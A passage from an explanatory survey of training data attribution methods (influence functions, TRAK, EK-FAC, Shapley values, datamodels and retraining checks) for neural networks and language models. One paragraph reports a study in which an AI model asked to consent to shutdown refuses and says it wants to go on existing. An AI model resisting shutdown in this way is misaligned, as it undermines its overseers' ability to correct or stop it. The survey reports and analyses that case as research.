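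In practice, TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints instead of every step, and often only some of the model's layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd object that its theory assumes training on one example at a time with plain gradient descent, which would be far too slow for real models. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that examples with unusually large gradients can also get inflated scores. The usual remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so only its direction counts.

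### Compressing the gradients: TRAK and TrackStar

A program could store gradients and reuse them for new questions, but they take up a lot of space. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each of the 365 million training passages that Chang and colleagues used would take nearly six million terabytes. Shrinking each gradient to 4,000 numbers would reduce the total to about three terabytes.

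*Random projection* shrinks gradients while roughly preserving their dot products. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (2, −1) have a dot product of 6 − 1 = 5. Adding up the entries of each gives 4 and 1, whose product is 4. Flipping the sign of the second entry in both before adding gives 2 and 3, whose product is 6. The average of 4 and 6 is 5, which is the dot product. Gradients with billions of entries have too many sign patterns to try them all, but averaging over a few thousand random ones gives a good approximation, with some noise.

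*TRAK* (2023) treats the network as a linear model near its final parameters and compresses the gradients by random projection. Its curvature matrix covers only the compressed gradients, so it is small enough to invert directly. To reduce noise, TRAK averages the scores over several separately trained models. The paper applies the method to image classifiers, to the language models BERT and mT5, and to CLIP, a model that links images with text. TRAK requires a differentiable model, and its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation fits. Training several copies is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

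TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues compared with keyword search, needs only one model. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), it estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients of both training examples and queries vary together, which takes one pass over the training gradients. It corrects each gradient for this curvature, then divides it by its length to keep outliers from dominating. The resulting score is a similarity between −1 and 1, which can rank examples but no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

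### Simplifying the curvature: K-FAC and EK-FAC

Researchers first developed K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, to speed up training. It relies on the fact that each weight in a layer connects one input to one output, so the weight's gradient is the activity at its input multiplied by the gradient at its output.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the curvature matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces those entries with two tables of a million entries each. One table records how the inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the output gradients. The curvature for any pair of weights is one number from the first table times one from the second, and inverting the two tables is enough to invert the layer's part of the matrix.

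K-FAC ignores any connection between layers and assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently. EK-FAC, the "eigenvalue-corrected" version, partly corrects for this by keeping the directions that K-FAC finds in the space of weights but remeasuring the curvature along each one. In Grosse and colleagues' tests, it was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when they had several targets. Sindlinger and colleagues, who worked with much smaller models and compressed gradients, found that the correction didn't clearly improve on K-FAC.

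EK-FAC reduces the computation needed for the curvature but still requires a gradient for every training example. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to limit this work. The first ran a keyword search similar to BM25 and scored only the top 10,000 passages, which misses influential passages that share few words with the answer. The second compressed the targets' gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then computed each training gradient once and compared it with all the compressed ones. This avoids the bias towards shared words but is worthwhile only for someone with many questions to ask at once.

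### Unrolling the training run: SOURCE and MAGIC

All the methods so far either start from a finished model or, like TracIn, add up separate steps. *Unrolling* follows a change in one example's weight through every later step. In the one-parameter model, if the first example has weight *w*, the first step takes θ to 2 + 0.4*w*. The second step moves θ a tenth of the way back to 2, to 2 + 0.36*w*. Changing *w* from 1 to 0 therefore moves the final θ from 2.36 to 2, exactly as leaving out the example does. Unrolling thus captures the interaction that TracIn missed. It still uses a straight-line estimate for the loss, so it predicts an effect of 0.46, while the true effect is 0.59.

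Unrolling a real network's training requires the parameters and curvature at every step, which amounts to repeating the whole training run. SOURCE (2024) divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints. MAGIC (2025) replays the run and computes the derivative exactly. Sindlinger and colleagues say that both methods could agree more closely with the leave-one-out effect, but left them out of their comparison because they don't scale well to many queries.

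You can also estimate influence without computing gradients for training examples. When the target is a loss, swapping it with the training example doesn't change the result of the influence formula. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use this kind of reversal in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train one copy of the model for ten steps towards a generated text and another for ten steps away from it, then rank training examples by how much their loss differs between the copies. Measuring a loss takes less computation than computing a gradient. But because the method ranks by the size of the difference, it can't distinguish examples that support an output from those that work against it.

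| Method | Needs, besides the data | Main cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with LiSSA | Final model | Up to thousands of steps per target, plus a gradient for every example | Accuracy when a removal moves the parameters far |
| TracIn | Checkpoints and step sizes | A gradient for every example at each checkpoint | Curvature and effects on later steps |
| TRAK | Several trained models | Training the models, plus a gradient for every example in each | Detail lost in compression and in the linear approximation |
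| TrackStar | Final model | A pass over all gradients to estimate curvature, then scoring | The size of an effect |
| K-FAC and EK-FAC | Final model | A one-time curvature estimate, plus a gradient for every example | Connections between layers |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints from several stages | Gradients and a curvature estimate for each segment | Changes within a segment |
| MAGIC | Everything required to repeat the training exactly | A replay of the training for each target | Cheap answers to many questions |
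| Berdoz and colleagues' reversal | Final model | A few training steps per target, plus two losses for every example | The direction of an effect |

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks break this assumption. Many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, so retraining has no single correct result. The loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and then H⁻¹ is undefined or misleading. Developers also usually stop training before the minimum, to save money or to keep the model from fitting noise.

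The standard fix is *damping*, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. In the example with four numbers, a damping of 0.5 would shrink the estimated move from −1.5 to −1. Many methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is computed as if the network's outputs changed linearly with the parameters. For the usual losses, this matrix never has negative curvature. These fixes make the calculation possible but change the quantity it estimates.

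Koh and Liang's first results were encouraging. For an image network that hadn't finished training, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing parameters, not from scratch. In later tests on larger networks, the predictions often agreed poorly with the results of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*

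"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" identifies five reasons why influence function estimates differ from the results of retraining. Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the existing model. The formula also includes damping, which keeps the parameters near their current values. Retraining completes any unfinished training. The formula assumes that effects are linear, and methods such as LiSSA solve it only approximately. In the neural networks tested, the first three differences mattered much more than the linear assumption and the approximate solution.

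The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrate the effect of unfinished training. Suppose training stopped at θ = 5 instead of 4. Retraining to the end without the 10 gives θ = 2, a change of −3. One unit of that change comes from finishing the training, which would have taken θ from 5 to 4 even with the 10 included.

Bae and colleagues argue that the formula approximates a different quantity, which they call the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. It describes how the existing model changes when someone adjusts it to do worse on one example while keeping its parameters, and its predictions on the training data, close to what they were. In the unfinished case, without damping, this means balancing staying near 5 against moving away from 10. The best balance is at θ = 3.33, a change of −1.67. The influence formula gives ¼ × (5 − 10) = −1.25, which is closer to −1.67 than to the −3 from retraining.

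For networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits, the correlations between the formula's estimates and three kinds of measured effect were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the existing model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

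Each network's results come from only 20 deleted examples, so the individual correlations with retraining are unreliable, and the −0.55 doesn't show that the formula's estimates are reversed. But the difference between the last column and the other two is far too consistent to be due to chance. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than what people usually want to know.

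One weakness of this defence is that the PBRF is an unusual objective, which Wei and colleagues note is tailored to be close to influence functions. High agreement with the PBRF doesn't show that anyone wants to know it. In their NeurIPS 2025 paper, they instead ask how sensitive the final model is to an example under further training, which is still a local question but a more ordinary one.

The derivation doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss or finished training. If further training is brief and curvature is ignored, the estimate reduces to the dot product of two gradients, which is TracIn with only the final checkpoint. Including curvature gives the influence function plus a term, which earlier work drops, for the movement that further training would cause anyway. A very large damping constant outweighs the curvature and leaves an estimate proportional to the dot product.

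Wei and colleagues then compared eight gradient-based methods with actual further training, averaged over 100 random orderings of the data. On tabular data such as credit records, the plain dot product did well at first but got worse as training continued. Influence functions with LiSSA stayed steady but never matched the dot product's best results. On photographs and movie-review sentences, every method agreed much less with further training, and Wei and colleagues concede that the estimates may not resemble it at all. TRAK did badly throughout, but they could use only its single-model version, which lacks the averaging across models that makes TRAK work well.

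Changing the question therefore describes more accurately what the mathematics estimates, but it does not make the estimates reliable. A high score shows only that the model's output is sensitive to the example, not that a model trained without it would have given a different answer.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on large language models in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in approximating the curvature and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. If so, even a perfect calculation of how the parameters would change might identify the wrong training examples.

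### From borrowed words to shared themes

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, were the first to apply influence functions to language models with billions of parameters. The largest models anyone had analysed this way before had 300 million. They used EK-FAC on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million passages for most questions.

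In one test, a user told an AI assistant that it was about to be shut down and asked for its consent. The assistant refused and said it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words with this reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew says goodbye to its computer, Hal. Another influential passage was about a man close to death in a desert.

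The scores also show how little any one passage contributed. A score of 1 means adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. For the eight questions Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage found scored that high, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Still, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence in the 22-billion-parameter model. The reply about being shut down therefore can't be attributed to the Hal scene alone, which at most represents many stories in which a character wants to go on living.

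Surprisingly, a passage had significant influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. For a prompt about the first US president, text that mentions the presidency before naming George Washington can be influential, but text that gives the same facts in the opposite order has almost no influence.

These results cover only part of what produced the assistant's replies. The calculations used smaller models that had only been pretrained, while the assistant was a larger, fine-tuned model. The calculations also covered only the layers that process each token separately, and treated the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, as fixed. The Hal scene may help explain why the assistant could produce a reply like this, but not why fine-tuning led it to do so.

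### Learning a procedure instead of an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the same method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) to study how models solve mathematical problems. A model that answers "(7 − 4) × 7" correctly might have found the answer in its training data or learned how to do arithmetic. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations.

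A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope problem tended to influence its answers to other slope problems in a similar way, even though the numbers were different. For factual questions, a document's influence on one answer mostly didn't predict its influence on another. The pattern also mostly disappeared when Ruis and colleagues tried control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Some of the similarity came from the way the answers laid out their steps, but most seemed to come from the procedure for solving the problem.

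They then looked for the answers themselves in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The top documents for reasoning questions often explained or carried out the method instead. For the slope problems, code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line through two points. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so its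 high influence doesn't by itself show that more code would help.

The missing answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the data contained few complete answers. A search of part of the collection found a full answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, although it found individual steps for 13. The agreement between different slope problems is more convincing, since it doesn't depend on whether any answer was in the data. It suggests that the model gets a slope right because of many interchangeable documents of one kind, rather than any particular page.

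Ruis and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, that the models relied on rare documents containing the answers. The 5 million documents contain about 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data that could easily have missed such documents. They think this explanation is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and point out that the documents they did find were clearly relevant.

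The omission of fine-tuning data is harder to dismiss. The models that wrote the answers had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, but the calculation scored only pretraining documents. If the fine-tuning data included worked solutions to similar problems, those solutions may have taught the models part of the same procedure, but they couldn't appear in the ranking.

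## Measuring influence by retraining on changed data

Researchers can measure the influence of training data directly by changing the data, training the model again, and comparing the results. Ruis and colleagues, by contrast, could only estimate how much pages about slopes helped their models solve slope problems. Retraining requires no gradients and no assumptions about the shape of the loss, so it works with any kind of model. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that even laypeople can understand the method.

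The basic measurement is the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for all *n* training examples takes *n* + 1 models: one trained on all the examples, and *n* that each leave out a different one. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that means 50,001 networks. If the networks are saved, they can be run on new inputs to measure the effects there without more training.

Apart from the computation they require, leave-one-out effects have two weaknesses. They miss the influence of examples that have substitutes elsewhere in the data, and random variation between training runs can be much larger than the effects themselves.

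### Two copies, either of which is enough

Suppose a spam filter classifies a certain message correctly if its training data include example *a*, its exact copy *b*, or both, and wrongly if they include neither. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Removing either copy alone leaves the score at 1, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0, even though removing both would lower the score to 0.

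The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, deals with this by building up the dataset one example at a time. It credits each example with the improvement it brings when it arrives, then averages over every possible order:

| Order of arrival | Credit to *a* | Credit to *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *b* | 1 | 0 |
| *b*, then *a* | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied this to training data. Let V(S) be the performance of a model trained on a subset S, such as its accuracy on test cases. The data Shapley value of example *i* is

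(1/*n*) × the sum over all S without *i* of [V(S with *i*) − V(S)] / (number of such subsets the same size as S).

In other words, the formula averages what the example adds at each dataset size, then averages over the sizes.

Ghorbani and Zou set three conditions for valuing people's data fairly. An example has zero value if adding it never changes performance, whatever the other data. Two examples have the same value if adding either one to the same other data always changes performance by the same amount. If performance is a sum of scores, such as one per test case, an example's value is the sum of its values for each score. They state that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant multiplier, meets all three conditions.

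Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, explain that the Shapley value is one of a family of formulas that meet these conditions, as does the leave-one-out effect. Only the Shapley value also meets a fourth condition, that the values add up to the performance of the model trained on all the data. For the two copies, the Shapley values add up to 1, which is the filter's score, while the leave-one-out effects add up to 0. The fourth condition matters for dividing a payment, but Wang and Jia note that many uses, such as finding bad data, need only a ranking.

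Deleting *a* would leave the score unchanged, not halve it, even though *a* has a Shapley value of ½. The leave-one-out effect of 0 is therefore the right answer for someone deciding whether to delete *a*.

The exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data, which means about a million models for 20 examples. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders of the examples. For each order, they add one example at a time and retrain after each addition. They stop once performance is close to that of the full dataset and count the remaining examples as adding nothing. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that a dataset of *n* examples usually requires around *n* orders, or *n*² training runs. For 1,000 examples, that is about a million models, though small ones.

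Valuing whole data sources takes far fewer retrainings than valuing individual examples. Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 health centres that supplied patient records to UK Biobank, a large medical database. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the patients who developed the disease didn't differ significantly in age from those who didn't. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this may be why the centre's value was negative, which would explain its effect better than a list of its patients could.

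### When the same data give different models

A program's *seed* is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the network's initial parameters and the order of the examples. Wang and Jia valued CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in their seeds. Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between runs, it averaged 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values, so a ranking from any one run was almost useless.

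Averaging over many seeds reduces the noise, but measuring a small effect takes a huge number of runs. Suppose removing an example raises the loss on an answer by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Getting the uncertainty down to half the effect requires training about 80,000 models with the example and 80,000 without it. If removing a group of examples raises the loss by 0.1, eight models of each kind are enough.

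Wang and Jia propose another remedy, the *Banzhaf value*, which gives equal weight to every subset rather than to every subset size. They prove that, among formulas that meet the first three conditions, it tolerates the most noise before two examples with clearly different values swap ranks. Like the Shapley value, it gives two copies ½ each, but it gives three copies ¼ each instead of ⅓, so the values no longer add up to 1.

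The random seed can matter more than the data even when half the data change. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained image networks on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds for each half. For a typical test image, the variance due to the seed was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of half. The ratio was 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Those two models started from fixed pretrained parameters, while the image networks started from random ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

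Vary and colleagues also correct for the noise by estimating its variance from as few as two seeds per subset and subtracting it. This lets them calculate the linear datamodeling score, a standard check on attribution methods, with two to five times fewer training runs than the usual five seeds per subset require.

The natural control for any retraining experiment is to rerun training on unchanged data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses this control to compare fine-tuning recipes for a language model, because a difference between two recipes means little unless it exceeds the spread from rerunning one of them.

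Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task, makes the problem worse. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports that the strength of the trained behaviour was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 in three runs with identical settings. The gradient measures that best picked out the relevant attempts also changed from run to run. The meaning of "removing an example" is less clear too. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing an example may change how the model behaves, and so change the training data it generates from then on. Replaying the old attempts without the example would miss that part of its effect.

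### Datamodels: predicting the result of retraining

Leave-one-out retraining is wasteful because each model provides evidence about only one example. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a cheaper method, by Feldman and Zhang, that trains a few thousand models on random 70% samples of the data. The influence of an example is the average loss of the models that didn't see it, minus the average loss of those that did. For CIFAR-10 this took 4,000 models instead of 50,001. (Applied to an example's effect on the model's prediction for that same example, it gives a memorisation score.)

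The comparison doesn't extend to groups, though. Only about six models in a million would happen to leave out all of ten chosen examples.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, get around this by fitting a linear model to the results. For one test image, they train networks on random subsets of the training data, one network per subset, and record each network's *margin*, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means the network classifies the image correctly. The linear model predicts the margin based on which training images were in the subset.

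Here is how that might look with six training images, A to F, and subsets of three:

| Training images | Margin on the test image |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 |
| A, D, E | 2 |
| B, D, F | 0 |
| C, E, F | −1 |

One formula that fits all four results starts at −1, adds 3 if A is present, and 1 if B is present. It predicts a margin of 3 for training on all six images, 0 without A, and −1 without A and B, so removing both should make the network get the test image wrong.

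Four results are too few to determine six weights, and CIFAR-10 requires 50,000, one for each training image. Ilyas and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, because they assume each prediction depends on only some of the training images. They also train 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and up to 1.5 million on random tenths. Each network trained on half the data took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight of them could train the 300,000 in about a week. The same networks can be used for every test image.

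The predictions were very accurate. On new random halves, predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with actual margins averaged over 100 networks per half. A harder test is to remove images chosen for their apparent importance to one prediction, because the formula was not fitted to training sets like that. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.96. On a set of satellite photographs, it was 0.90.

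They also used the formula to find small sets of training images whose removal would flip a prediction. Removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough for about half of 300 test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. Retraining confirmed the flip in over 90% of the 300 cases. A flip counted only if several retrained networks got the image wrong on average, so seed noise can't easily explain these results, as it could for the neighbour removals that Yadav and Chaudhuri tried. Relabelling images had a larger effect than removing them. Changing the labels of 35 chosen images flipped half the predictions.

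A linear formula has trouble with substitutes, however. In the spam filter, adding one copy helps only if the other is missing, so its average effect depends on how much of the data each training set contains:

| Share of the data in each training set | Average effect of adding one copy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 |

The last row is the leave-one-out effect, and the Shapley value of ½ is the average over all sizes. A datamodel fitted on random halves of the training data gives each copy a weight of about ½. It correctly predicts that removing both copies lowers the score by 1, but wrongly predicts that removing one copy lowers it by ½. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the best formula may not be linear, and they found that datamodels fitted at different subset sizes were better at predicting different kinds of removal.

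### How data change the spread of outcomes

Datamodels predict the average result over random seeds, but a training example can affect a decision without changing that average. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score above 0.5, and every model trained with a certain past case gives an applicant 0.6. Without that case, half the models give 0.9 and half give 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but the applicant's chance of approval falls from 100% to 50%.

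*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. It defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without that example. This difference can be measured by the change in the average, the change in the variance, or the *Wasserstein distance*, which is how far outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the applicant, the average stays the same, the variance rises by 0.09 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.3.

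In a small test with one input variable, removing the example that most affected the distribution of predictions shifted their average only modestly but made them much more uncertain. A different example had the largest effect on the average.

Measuring distributions by retraining would take more runs than measuring averages. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead train models with many seeds on the full data, then use unrolling or an influence function to estimate where each run would have ended without the example. On MNIST, they used this method to choose images whose removal should make the outcome vary less but barely change the average, and the prediction held when they retrained.

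Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution, so even a perfect estimate would agree poorly with a handful of retrained models. Noise would be another reason for the low correlations that Bae and colleagues found between influence functions and retraining, besides the differences in what the two measure. The evidence from Mlodozeniec and colleagues comes from small models and datasets, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement in large language models is noise.

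### What this means for one trained model

A distributional analysis describes the range of models a training procedure can produce, but a refused applicant wants to know about the model that refused the loan. The analysis might show that 80% of models trained with certain past cases refuse this applicant, compared with 30% of those trained without them. That is good evidence that the cases matter, but it doesn't establish whether the bank's own model would still have refused the applicant if it had been trained without them.

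In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) make the question answerable by fixing the seed and everything else that varies between runs, so that each dataset produces exactly one model. When they removed random 1% samples from CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, against 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The comparison puts those methods at a disadvantage because they predict averages across runs and the test used a single seed. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the removals grew towards 20% of the data.

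An effect measured with one fixed seed may also be specific to that seed. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that random variation between training runs is often larger than the influence of a single example. They recommend trusting an attribution only when the example affects the prediction consistently across runs, which they found happens only rarely.

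Whether to fix the random seed when retraining depends on how the result will be used. A person contesting a decision needs to know about the model that made it, so fixing the seed makes sense. A developer who plans to clean the data and train a new model needs effects that hold across seeds, because the new run will involve different randomness.

### When to retrain and when to estimate

The choice of method depends mainly on how many complete training runs the budget allows, which depends on the size of the model. The number of questions also matters, because some methods require separate training runs for each question, while others train one set of models and reuse it for all of them.

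| Budget in training runs | Approach |
|---|---|
| Less than one | Estimate influence from gradients |
| 3 to 5 per question | Use MAGIC, if the original run is exactly repeatable |
| About 16 | Retrain with and without one suspected group, using eight seeds each |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | Train on random subsets to measure the average effects of single examples |
| Hundreds of thousands | Fit datamodels to predict the effects of removing groups |

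The figure of 16 runs applies when removing the group has an effect about as large as the variation between seeds. An effect four times weaker needs sixteen times as many runs. MAGIC takes less compute than a shared pool of 2,000 to 4,000 models until the number of questions reaches somewhere between 400 and 1,300, but its answers are for one model rather than the average over models that the pool gives.

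Estimation and retraining also work well together. Ilyas and colleagues used their fitted formula to choose which images to remove, then trained only a few networks per test image to check the result. Someone studying a large language model can similarly use gradient estimates to find the top candidates, then test them by retraining. If the candidates are fine-tuning examples, only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. If they are pretraining documents, retraining is usually practical only on a smaller model, whose answers may depend on different documents.

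## Checking whether an attribution is right

An attribution method ranks whatever data it searches, so it returns a top ten even when it has failed, and some of those documents will probably look relevant. Retraining gives much better evidence than reading the list but takes far more computation, so it makes sense to start with tests that need less. A careful user would compare the ranking with random choice and keyword search, remove the top-ranked data and retrain, repeat the retraining with other seeds, and try the method on cases where the cause is known.

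### Random choice and keyword search

A useful ranking has to beat a random one, but that is easy when the search covers little data, so a good score on a small test can be misleading. Early tests of fact tracing mixed the supporting sentences with only about 300 others for each question. Chang and colleagues scored methods by *mean reciprocal rank*, which gives a question 1 point if the first supporting sentence ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on, then averages the points. Their version of TRAK scored 0.401 on the small test but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

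BM25 is a harder baseline to beat. It doesn't use the model, so if an attribution method can't beat BM25 at some task, there is little reason to compute gradients for that task.

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first benchmark for this comparison. They found facts that a language model got wrong, fine-tuned it on sentences stating those facts until it got them right, and tested how well each method could find those sentences. BM25 did better than TracIn and a method that compares the model's internal representations.

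The test favoured BM25 because the questions shared names and wording with the sentences that answered them. The model may also have partly learned some of the "new" facts already, in which case fine-tuning changed the model little and left little for a gradient method to detect. Akyürek and colleagues call this *saturation*. They therefore made a second test from invented facts about invented entities, each spelled several ways, such as "4-entity" and "IV-entity". The attribution methods were much more competitive with BM25 on this test, especially when the wording varied.

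*FASTTRACK* (2024) confirms that BM25 depends on shared wording, since paraphrasing the questions made its results much worse. TracIn had a similar weakness, favouring training examples that shared the question's missing word or format, whether or not they stated the fact.

A method that is worse than BM25 at finding statements may still be better at measuring influence, as Chang and colleagues' comparison with TrackStar showed. Testing whether it is better requires changing the training data.

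### Removing the top-ranked data

The simplest retraining test removes a method's highest-ranked examples, retrains the model and checks whether the behaviour weakens. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods on language models, using facts from the 2022 benchmark. They fine-tuned models on 6,708 examples, including ten supporting examples for each fact. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are below, where LESS is a method that compares gradients after adjusting them for how the optimizer updates the model.

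| Method | Supporting examples found in the top 50 | Correct answers after removing the top ten and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 86.6% | 39.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 37.0% | 40.0% |
| LESS | 3.6% | 29.3% |

LESS found almost none of the sentences that state the facts, but removing the training examples it chose did the most damage. Someone choosing a method by the middle column would therefore have picked the wrong one for explaining the model's answers.

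The experiment has no comparison with removing ten random examples, so the last column doesn't show how much of the fall from 100% each method caused. Jiao and colleagues tested only answers that the original model had got right in all five attempts. Some of those were probably lucky, so the rate would have fallen below 100% after any retraining. This affects all the methods equally, so the differences between them are still informative.

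Removing the ten highest-scoring examples also tests only the top of the ranking. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests all the scores together. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data and train a model on each. They predict each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset, then measure the actual output. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, usually averaged over many target outputs.

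Suppose a method gives four training examples the scores A = 5, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 0, and the target is the probability of a certain answer.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted order | Measured probability | Actual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| C, D | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

For *m* subsets, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*m*(*m*² − 1)). The differences here are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so their squares add up to 2, and the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

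With four subsets, 4 of the 24 possible orders score 0.8 or higher, so a random ranking would do as well one time in six. A reliable score needs many more subsets. Jiao and colleagues say this requires hundreds of retrained models, which is why they left the LDS out of their benchmark.

A high LDS also doesn't guarantee accurate attributions. LDS compares only the order of predicted and actual results, so a method that overestimates every effect tenfold can still score 1. Random subsets rarely isolate the removal of one particular example, so a method can also score well while wrongly predicting the effect of deleting one of the two copies in the spam filter's training data.

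### Repeating with other seeds

A single retrained model may differ from the original by chance. Jiao and colleagues averaged five runs of each retrained model, but all five used the same trained parameters, so the average evens out randomness in how the model picks its words but not in how the training turned out. For Llama 3.2 1B, removing the training examples LESS chose left 30.4% of answers correct, compared with 35.7% for BM25's choices, and another training run could erase a gap that small. The more convincing evidence is that removing LESS's choices did the most damage in all three models they tried.

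A proper check needs three sets of models, each trained with several seeds: one set on all the data, one without the top-ranked examples, and one without the same number of random examples. The first set shows how much the behaviour varies when only the seed changes, and the third shows the effect of removing that much data at random. If the top-ranked examples matter, removing them should change the behaviour clearly more than changing the seed or removing random examples does.

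### Planting a cause

If researchers put something false into the training data, they know where the model learned it. Jiao and colleagues chose 20 pairs of names, replaced one name in each pair with the other in half of its examples, and fine-tuned models on the altered data. For example, the data said that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada instead of Italy. The model then also answered "Canada" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died, and the researchers tested whether attribution methods could find the altered examples.

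This swap removed BM25's advantage, as intended. In Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 found 31% of the altered examples in its top 50, while cosine similarity between gradients and similarity between the model's internal representations both found 63%. But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples per name and retrained, the model gave the planted answer 1% of the time after the gradient method's removals and 20% of the time after the representation method's. Two methods can therefore find planted examples equally often and still differ in whether they find the ones that most affect the model's answer. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-1B, where the rates were 12.7% and 13.3%.

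Gradient methods didn't always work well either. The plain dot product, which doesn't correct for the length of the gradients, found only 23% of the altered examples in Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than BM25.

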